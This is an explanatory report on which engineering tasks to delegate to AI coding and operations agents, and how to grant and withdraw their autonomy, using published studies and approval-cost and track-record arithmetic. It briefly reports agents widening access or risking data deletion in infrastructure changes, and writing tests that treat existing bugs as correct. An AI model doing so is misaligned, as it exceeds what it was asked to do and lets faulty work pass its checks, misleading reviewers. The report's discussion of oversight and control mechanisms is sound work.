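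Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories for up to a year. Developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but more of the changes to agent-written lines were bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. Agents' code also needed about 6% more upkeep, relative to people's, for every additional ten percentage points of work that a project merged without review. Projects that review less may differ in other ways, but the association is a reason to be careful about dropping review.

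Even these findings depend on how researchers measure. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of one analysis on the same 854,139 lines. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions showed that Devin's code needed changing sooner than people's. Only three did when they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. They also found that Xia and Miller's result on bug fixes depends on how bug-fix commits are identified.

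These follow-up rates combine all kinds of tasks, so they can't show whether documentation holds up better than features. The best evidence about a single kind of task comes from performance fixes, and it isn't encouraging. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three improved performance less than promised, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Only 11% of all the fixes in the study included a performance test or benchmark, so most maintainers had to trust the claimed speedup or measure it themselves.

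### Cleanup, migrations and tests

The cleanup work that did so well on the .NET runtime can be large. One job removed two settings that had become meaningless because the project no longer supported old versions. It changed 112 files and deleted 2,404 lines. Search-and-replace wouldn't have been enough, because the job also required removing code that could no longer run.

The agent at first searched only part of the repository and missed many occurrences, until the engineer told it to search everywhere. The program still builds with the leftovers in place, so a successful build wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but a text search for the two names would have found it in seconds. Cleanup suits agents well partly because it is often this simple to check that the work is complete.

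Migrations repeat one kind of change across a large body of code, for example to replace an outdated library. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out in 12 months. A program located the places to change, and a language model wrote edits. The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, and the model generated 74% of the changes and 69% of the edits. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

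The developers made that estimate themselves, and people can badly misjudge how much time they save. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) also reports large savings across several kinds of migration, but without a formal comparison. The savings are still plausible because a team has to describe a migration only once. Google's migrations averaged about 15 changes each, so an hour spent on a careful description adds only four minutes per change.

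Tests are a more awkward case. About two-thirds of the lines the agent added to the .NET runtime were test code. Microsoft counts testing among the agent's strengths, but warns that it writes too many tests and sometimes writes one that treats an existing bug as correct behavior. Such a test fails when somebody fixes the bug, which makes the right fix look like a mistake. Reviewers should therefore ask where each expected answer came from, and be suspicious if the agent got it by running the current code.

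All of this work needs reviewing. The same engineer once opened nine pull requests from his phone during a flight and estimated that they created five to nine hours of review for his colleagues.

### When a script is the better choice

Google doesn't want agents to take over every task they could do. In *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, its engineers Malesevic and Heiser write that work ordinary automation already handles, or could easily handle, doesn't need an AI replacement as long as the existing method meets the business's needs.

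A script is better than an agent when the steps are known and the inputs don't vary much. It costs almost nothing to run and needs a thorough check only when someone changes it. If a script takes eight hours to write and checking an agent's result takes five minutes per run, the script breaks even on time after 96 runs. If an agent drafts the script and a person needs only an hour to review it, the script breaks even after 12 runs.

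It is often best to have the agent write a script for the task, because people can inspect the script before it changes anything. When .NET moved to a new version of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every written character, the Copilot agent wrote tools to automate the update, and the project merged them.

Agents that update dependencies can duplicate the work of bots such as Dependabot and Renovate, which have proposed new library versions for years. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) found that 88% of the pull requests from such bots in its sample were upgrades. Agents also did worst relative to people on upgrades. Barrak and colleagues examined ten rejected agent upgrades that developers had submitted. Automation had closed four as stale, and newer updates had replaced three. Microsoft also reports that other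 bots sometimes make its agent's upgrades redundant.

The dependency updates in the example backlog should therefore be split between a bot and the agent. The bot can propose the new version and run the tests. If the tests fail because the library has changed, the agent can adapt the code, which no fixed script could do.

### Finding the cause of an incident

In operations, the criteria favor read-only work, such as finding the cause of an outage, because an engineer can check the agent's answer against the logs before anything changes.

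Google has the clearest published results. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit a 10% cut in its average time to mitigate an incident to a system that searches monitoring data, responder instructions and similar past incidents, then suggests a single likely cause and steps to verify it. They credit a cut of about 44% to investigation dashboards, which run over a hundred specialized checks and collect the evidence in one place. For an incident that would otherwise take an hour, these cuts would save about six and 26 minutes, respectively.

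The smaller figure is more reliable because it comes from an A/B test, in which some responders get the tool and others don't. The 44% applies only to supported incidents, and teams may well have built checks for the familiar problems first.

AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents. It repairs minor ones alone but needs a person's approval for critical operations. If it can't find the cause, it passes its notes to an engineer, who doesn't have to start from scratch. Google's paper includes an example of the agent getting the cause wrong and failing to fix the problem, but it gives no overall success rate. The results therefore support using agents for diagnosis much more strongly than letting them make repairs.

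### The work that people usually keep

Four kinds of work usually stay with people: handling secrets such as passwords and keys, granting access roles, deleting or overwriting data, and making exceptions to policy. The first three stay with people because of the harm a mistake could do. An exception to policy also needs someone who can accept the risk on the organization's behalf.

Carelessness in agents' code is a weaker reason than it might seem to keep them from managing passwords and keys. Kraishan searched for passwords and keys written directly into code, a common way to leak them, and found signs of them in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, though Claude Code's rate was 3.3%. These figures cover only the code agents write, so they aren't evidence of how agents would manage a company's keys.

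Agents already do some of this reserved work as part of other tasks. Barrak and colleagues studied 349,156 pull requests to infrastructure code, such as Terraform files that describe cloud systems, and found that agents had written at least part of about 38,600 of them. One column of the table shows how often maintainers merged these changes compared with people's changes of the same kind in the same repository. That column covers only pull requests that a developer or bot submitted with an agent's work in them, while the other two columns cover all of the agents' pull requests.

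| Kind of change | Merge rate compared with people's | Might destroy stored data | Widens permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing settings | 0.6 points lower | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| Adding to an existing module | 0.4 points lower | 5.6% | 24.1% |
| Moving to another platform or tool | 0.8 points higher | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Removing resources | 2.3 points lower | 27.9% | 1.7% |
| Upgrading versions | 11.6 points lower | 3.4% | 1.1% |
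| Documentation | 6.5 points lower | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Almost a quarter of the agents' additions to existing modules widened access, although a task like "add a storage bucket" doesn't sound like an access change. A rule that reserves tickets labelled "permissions" for people would miss most of these. Software should inspect the change itself and send it to a person if it widens access or deletes something that holds data.

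Barrak and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would delegate changes to settings and, more tentatively, fixes and formatting, but want targeted review for additions, moves and removals. They chose their thresholds after seeing the results, so the grouping is an untested suggestion. Language models assigned the labels, and the researchers describe the label for destroying data as tentative. The documentation labels were less reliable, with only seven correct out of the 20 that people checked.

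For almost every kind of change, maintainers merged pull requests the agent opened under its own name less often than those a person opened, usually by 6 to 12 percentage points. Maintainers may have been warier of the agent's name, or developers may have improved the work before submitting it themselves.

### Does success follow the criteria?

Agents haven't done better on tasks that are easier to reverse. Most of the coding studies can't test this, because a maintainer can close any pull request without harm. The infrastructure study can, and its agents did relatively well on removals and moves, about a quarter of which might destroy data, and worse on documentation, where a mistake is trivial to undo.

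Reversibility is still worth using as a criterion because it determines how much harm a failure does. A merge rate is at best a rough guide to how often the agent fails. If an organization ranked tasks by merge rate alone, it would let agents remove databases before it let them edit the manual.

Verifiability has better support as a criterion. When Microsoft first used its agent on the .NET runtime, the agent couldn't check its own work because it could neither download what it needed nor build the code. Maintainers merged 38.1% of those early pull requests, and 69% of later ones, after the team had fixed the setup and written instructions. The early month had only 24 pull requests, and the models improved later, but the monthly rate had already reached 69% in June 2025, within weeks of the first repairs.

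Performance work supports the same conclusion. The agent can write a complicated optimization if someone tells it exactly what to do, but it struggles to judge whether a change makes the program faster. Microsoft therefore taught it to request measurements from a benchmarking service. In one case, after disappointing results, the agent worked out that its approach was flawed and tried another. If checking is much of the problem, such tools should move performance work up from the bottom of the list.

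Difficulty also matters, and these studies can't fully separate it from verifiability. One .NET task, switching to a Windows encryption component, took more than 20 commits and ended in rejection. The agent couldn't test on Windows, which is a verification problem, but it also organized the code poorly, which a better test machine wouldn't have corrected. Separating the two effects would require giving agents equally hard tasks with and without good tests.

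Three results fit the ranking badly:

- **Tests** rank second in the example backlog but came near the bottom in AIDev. They still deserve an early place, because a bad new test does little harm if a reviewer catches it, but they will need more reviewing than their rank suggests.
- **Performance improvements** are often easy to undo and affect one function, yet agents do them poorly. A low cost of failure doesn't make a task worth delegating if the attempt usually fails.
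- **Removal** is the agents' best work on the .NET runtime, although deletion dominates the record of disasters. Version control keeps every deleted line of code, while a deleted database may have no copy.

### When waiting for approval does harm

Urgent repairs are the hardest case for a ranking based on caution, because the harm continues while the agent waits for an answer. Google considers delay so harmful that it gives agents only about two minutes to gather evidence about a new alert.

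A team can compare the cost of waiting with the benefit. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's repair is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong repair would do, and *k* the share of wrong repairs that the approver would catch. Let *d* be the cost of the outage per minute and *w* the minutes spent waiting. Approval is worth the wait only if:

*k* × *p* × *H* > *d* × *w*

Suppose an outage costs a shop $500 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to respond, so waiting for approval costs $5,000. An AI agent proposes restarting one faulty copy of a service. The agent is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong restart costs $40,000, and the engineer would catch 60% of the mistakes. Approval would therefore prevent an average loss of $1,200, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should go ahead. If a wrong repair would instead destroy $1 million worth of data, approval would prevent an average loss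 of $30,000 at the same error and catch rates, so the agent should wait.

Whether an agent must ask for approval should therefore depend on how much damage the repair could do, not on how serious the incident is. A serious outage does more harm each minute, so requiring approval for every repair during one delays the agent when delay is most harmful. Google's requirement of approval for "critical operations" makes sense if "critical" describes the repair rather than the incident.

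Whether approval is worth the wait can also depend on the time of day. If a wrong repair would cost $400,000, approval prevents an average loss of $12,000, which justifies a ten-minute wait during office hours. At 3 a.m. the engineer may need half an hour to wake up and log in. If the outage still costs $500 a minute, that wait costs $15,000, and the shop would do better to let the agent make the repair and tell the engineer afterwards.

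## When should an agent be given more autonomy, and when should it lose it?

The first ranking of a backlog depends on guesses about how often the agent will make mistakes, which the team can check against results after a few months. A task can move up because engineers have made its mistakes less harmful, for example by releasing feature flags in stages, or because the agent has made fewer mistakes than expected. Staged releases are easy to confirm, but it is much harder to tell what an agent's good record proves and how long it stays valid.

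### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the levels of autonomy that Google uses for agents in operations.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | What Google requires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing, though ordinary software raises alerts | Investigate, decide and repair | Nothing |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests causes | Decide on a repair and carry it out | Investigation tools that engineers actually use |
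| L2, partial | Also carries out repairs | Approve each plan first | Confidence in the agent's proposals, and a safe way to carry them out |
| L3, high | Repairs well-defined problems without approval | Handle new kinds of problems | High precision and reliability, with strong safety controls |
| L4, full | Plans several steps, watches the results and changes course if a repair fails | Set the limits | The ability to manage complex incidents from start to finish |

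The step from L2 to L3 is critical because at L3 nobody checks the agent's decision before it takes effect. Google requires "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on incidents where human experts have verified the right answer. It promotes an agent only for specific situations, so AI Operator can work at L3 on minor incidents and stay at L2 for critical operations.

Google sorts its test incidents into three tiers by label quality. Software labels the "bronze" incidents using rules of thumb. A program also labels the "silver" incidents, but Google calibrates the program's confidence against the "gold" incidents, which experts have verified. Label quality matters because an agent that always finds the right repair will score only 90% if 10% of the labels are wrong.

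Expert labels are tedious to produce, so Google collects them during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident under control, the system suggests a description of the repair, which the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects. Because this is an approval prompt, tired engineers may accept wrong labels.

Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents. A repair counts only if it exactly matches the verified one, including details such as which version of which program to roll back. Google hasn't published the success rate it requires, so other organizations can copy the method but have to choose their own threshold.

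The tests must also cover what the agent will do alone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of good analysis isn't evidence that an agent can act by itself, and that results from a sandbox are specific to that environment. For example, an agent that has correctly diagnosed 500 outages may still be bad at repairing them.

Even after an agent reaches L3, Actus lowers a request to L2 if the risk is high or production is behaving unusually. In an emergency, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent's actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 from all agents at once.

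### PagerDuty's thresholds

PagerDuty divides pull requests into 50 groups and wants evidence for each group before agents merge its pull requests without human review. It tracks the share of the agent's pull requests in each group that people approve without asking for changes. A group becomes eligible for automatic approval once PagerDuty has seen enough examples and the share stays above the group's threshold.

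The number of examples matters as much as the threshold. If people approve 19 of 20 pull requests unchanged, the rate is 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. With 190 of 200, the range narrows to 91–97%. Dividing pull requests into 50 groups makes the comparisons fairer, but a team whose agents open 200 a month would average only four per group.

PagerDuty classifies the risk of each task twice. One classifier rates the ticket and the agent's plan before coding starts, so high-risk work can get extra oversight early. Another checks the finished code and corrects the rating if necessary. Suppose the ticket is to rename a setting, and the plan mentions only an internal report. If the finished code also renames the setting in the billing program, the change moves to a riskier group before anyone decides whether to merge it.

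In July 2026, PagerDuty was still collecting evidence and the system made no merge decisions, so nobody knows yet how well the thresholds would work. Meta's RADAR already uses track records to decide which changes to merge. According to Adams and colleagues, each set of AI instructions needs 60 days without an incident, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Meta judges each set separately, so it can block one with a history of reverts while allowing another that makes identical changes. A good safety record can also raise the daily limit to as many as 2,000 changes.

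PagerDuty admits that its approval rate is an imperfect measure, because a reviewer who approves a pull request unchanged may have found the work excellent or may not have looked closely. Qi and colleagues add that where operators merge their own agents' work, the merge rate partly measures the operators' habits. The records may not even show whether a person made the decision. At the fintech startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), the engineer who directed the agents didn't record whether a person or an agent had accepted each change.

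*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also recommends testing reviewers with planted checks. Its rule for promoting an agent requires a low correction rate, a lower rate than three review periods earlier, and a person's explicit authorization. Requiring improvement seems like a mistake, because an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never qualify.

Independent checks are better evidence than approvals, because a reviewer can approve work without examining it. Khan and Kumar propose that agents should build on each other's work unsupervised only when at least 95% of the tasks they mark complete have independent verification. In the sessions they studied, the figure was 42%.

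### When autonomy removes the evidence for it

Once a group of changes merges automatically, people stop reviewing them, so the team no longer collects the approval data that justified the autonomy. PagerDuty identified this problem before giving its agents any such autonomy. Suppose reviewers approved 98% of an agent's dependency updates in June, and the team lets them merge automatically from July. If a new version of the agent does worse work in August, the dashboard will still show 98%, because nobody has reviewed an update since June.

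The team then needs other evidence. Reverts are the easiest to count, but they can overstate or understate the number of harmful changes, because a team may revert a harmless change as a precaution or repair a harmful one without reverting it.

Counting later repairs catches some of the faults that counting reverts misses, but it requires deciding which later changes were repairs. Searching for words such as "fix" is unreliable. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules and language models with 618 human labels. The models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, while the keyword rules did much worse.

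Incidents measure real harm, but they are rare. If one merge in 5,000 causes an incident, the first 1,000 merges have an 82% chance of causing none. Adams and colleagues also concede that Meta may fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that it can be hard to identify the cause when several changes went live at about the same time.

Reviewing a sample of the merged changes comes closest to replacing the lost data, and PagerDuty plans to do this. But a small sample can miss an uncommon fault. If 2% of changes are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers may also be more lenient with a change that is already live, because rejecting it creates work. Meta holds automatically approved changes for a set time, during which a person can still reject them, and a team could review its sample during a similar hold.

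PagerDuty also suggests returning a group to full human review from time to time. This would help with the bias of early adopters, who tend to believe in the system and interpret unclear results in its favor. The review produces the same kind of data that justified the autonomy, so the team can compare the two periods. But it takes a lot of reviewers' time, and people who have heard that the agent is reliable may check less carefully than they did at first.

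A sensible combination is to track reverts and incidents continuously, review a few changes every week, and return to full review after an important change to the agent or the system.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent has merged 300 changes and none has failed. An agent that fails 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about:

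3/*n*

This is the canary formula in reverse. If *p* is the failure rate, setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, calls for a few hundred clean runs in each test condition to support a claim that the damage rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number of clean runs needed for one in a billion at roughly three billion.

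The table applies the bound to five tasks from the ticket company's backlog, assuming that the agent never fails.

| Task | Runs per month | Time to show a rate below 1% | Time to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | 600 | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| Minor dependency update | 60 | 5 months | 42 years |
| Documentation fix | 24 | 1 year | 104 years |
| Access-role change | 12 | 2 years | 208 years |
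| Column-dropping migration | 3 | 8 years | 833 years |

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on what a failure costs. If each run saves *B* and each failure costs *H*, the team breaks even at a failure rate of *B*/*H*. To be 95% confident of at least breaking even, it needs about 3*H*/*B* runs with no failures.

At $100 an hour, a dependency update that saves 25 minutes is worth about $42. If a bad one costs $2,000 to find and undo, the agent needs about 144 clean runs, which takes less than three months. An access-role change saves five minutes, worth about $8. If a wrong one exposes the customer database and costs $500,000, the agent needs 180,000 clean runs, which would take 1,250 years.

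A track record can justify autonomy for frequent, recoverable tasks, but not for rare tasks where one failure would be catastrophic. Those tasks need protection that doesn't depend on the agent's reliability, such as delayed deletion or a narrower credential.

For frequent tasks, the team can extend autonomy in steps. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for a new type of aircraft. Flight tests can't show that the type will be safe for its whole lifetime, so at first the evidence only has to cover the first six months and the few aircraft in service by then. Those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet. Similarly, an agent with 300 clean runs could get permission for the next 300. If its failure rate were at the upper bound of 1%, it would fail about three times in those runs, which is acceptable for dependency updates but not for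 access to customer data.

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the runs are independent. If they may be correlated, clean runs are weaker evidence, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that the amount of testing required can become infeasible. If the 300 merges were ten batches of 30 nearly identical edits, in the worst case they would count as only ten independent runs, and the bound would rise from 1% to 26%. A few early failures can help, because they show that the runs don't all succeed or fail together.

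### What should reset the record

A record applies to one agent doing one kind of work. Hsu and colleagues define the agent to include the model version, the software around it, its tools, its credentials and the environment it runs in. They would normally void an earlier assessment if the agent moves to a new kind of work, gains a more consequential type of action, loses a critical safeguard or gets a new model that could change the tested behavior.

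According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests of a self-driving car support a claim about its reliability only if they used the same version of the software, so every new version needs some road testing.

That rule makes it hard for a coding agent to build a long record. If its supplier releases a new model every two months and the agent makes 60 dependency updates a month, it can complete only 120 before the record starts again. Even with no failures, the bound never falls below 2.5%. The team could keep the old model longer, but it would miss any improvements in the new one.

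The alternative is to carry over some of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies this for self-driving cars that stay in one city as the seasons change. The key assumption is that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. Higher scores on public benchmarks don't establish this for a new model, which could still be worse at a team's own migrations. A better test is to give the old and new models the same past tasks. Khan and Kumar propose such replays to check whether an upgrade has made an agent worse, and Google uses its nightly tests to decide whether to release new versions of its agents.

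A workable policy might treat changes like this:

| Change | What happens to the old record |
|---|---|
| New model | It counts in part, if the model does at least as well on past tasks and passes a period of full review |
| New tool or wider credential | It doesn't count for anything the agent couldn't do before |
| Loss of a safeguard, such as a test suite | It doesn't count until the safeguard is back |
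| Move to a different system | It is a reason to try the agent there, under full review |
| Change to the system itself, such as a new database | It still counts for tasks that don't involve the changed part |

Some of these changes may go unnoticed, for example if a colleague widens a credential to fix an urgent problem and forgets to narrow it again. Hsu and colleagues therefore raise the option of letting every assessment expire after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information.

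### Should an agent lose autonomy automatically?

PagerDuty leaves this decision to engineering leadership. Reverts and incidents inform the policy but don't automatically change it. Managers can also withdraw autonomy when nothing has gone wrong, for example before a major launch.

Others prefer automatic demotion. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. If too many repairs fail in one category of incident, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents alone and that none of their unnecessary repairs visibly affected customers. Without the number of repairs, readers can't calculate how strongly the lack of visible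 customer impact supports the system's safety.

Automatic demotion is faster than waiting for managers to decide. An agent merging 2,000 changes a day, Meta's highest limit, could merge about 5,000 faulty ones between Friday evening and a managers' meeting on Monday morning.

It also produces false alarms. If a rule demotes an agent after two failures in 50 runs, an agent that fails 10% of the time would trigger it in about 97% of 50-run periods, but one with an acceptable 1% failure rate would also trigger it in about 9%. For code changes, these false alarms are usually acceptable. If people review the next 50 changes at ten minutes each, a false alarm adds about eight hours of work, while a faulty agent that keeps its autonomy may do far more damage.

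Automatic demotion can backfire when repairs are urgent. A regional outage might make many repairs fail for reasons unrelated to the agents, and a rule like Malik's could then restrict them all to giving advice when engineers are busiest. Google reduces this problem by assessing each request separately and letting a person decide whether to stop all agents. But Actus may still require approval for a harmless repair just because production is in an unusual state.

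The best arrangement for most teams is to let software lower an agent's level immediately and have managers decide whether to restore it. Weber and Taneja's system demotes an agent automatically but needs a person's authorization to promote it again. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also suggests a waiting period to stop an agent near the threshold from switching back and forth. Managers should still be able to withdraw autonomy for reasons that no measurement covers, such as the launch.

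A gateway or a credential has to enforce the new limit, since an instruction to the agent isn't enough. The team should also rehearse stopping an agent halfway through a job, because an interrupted database migration may leave the system worse off than finishing or undoing it would.
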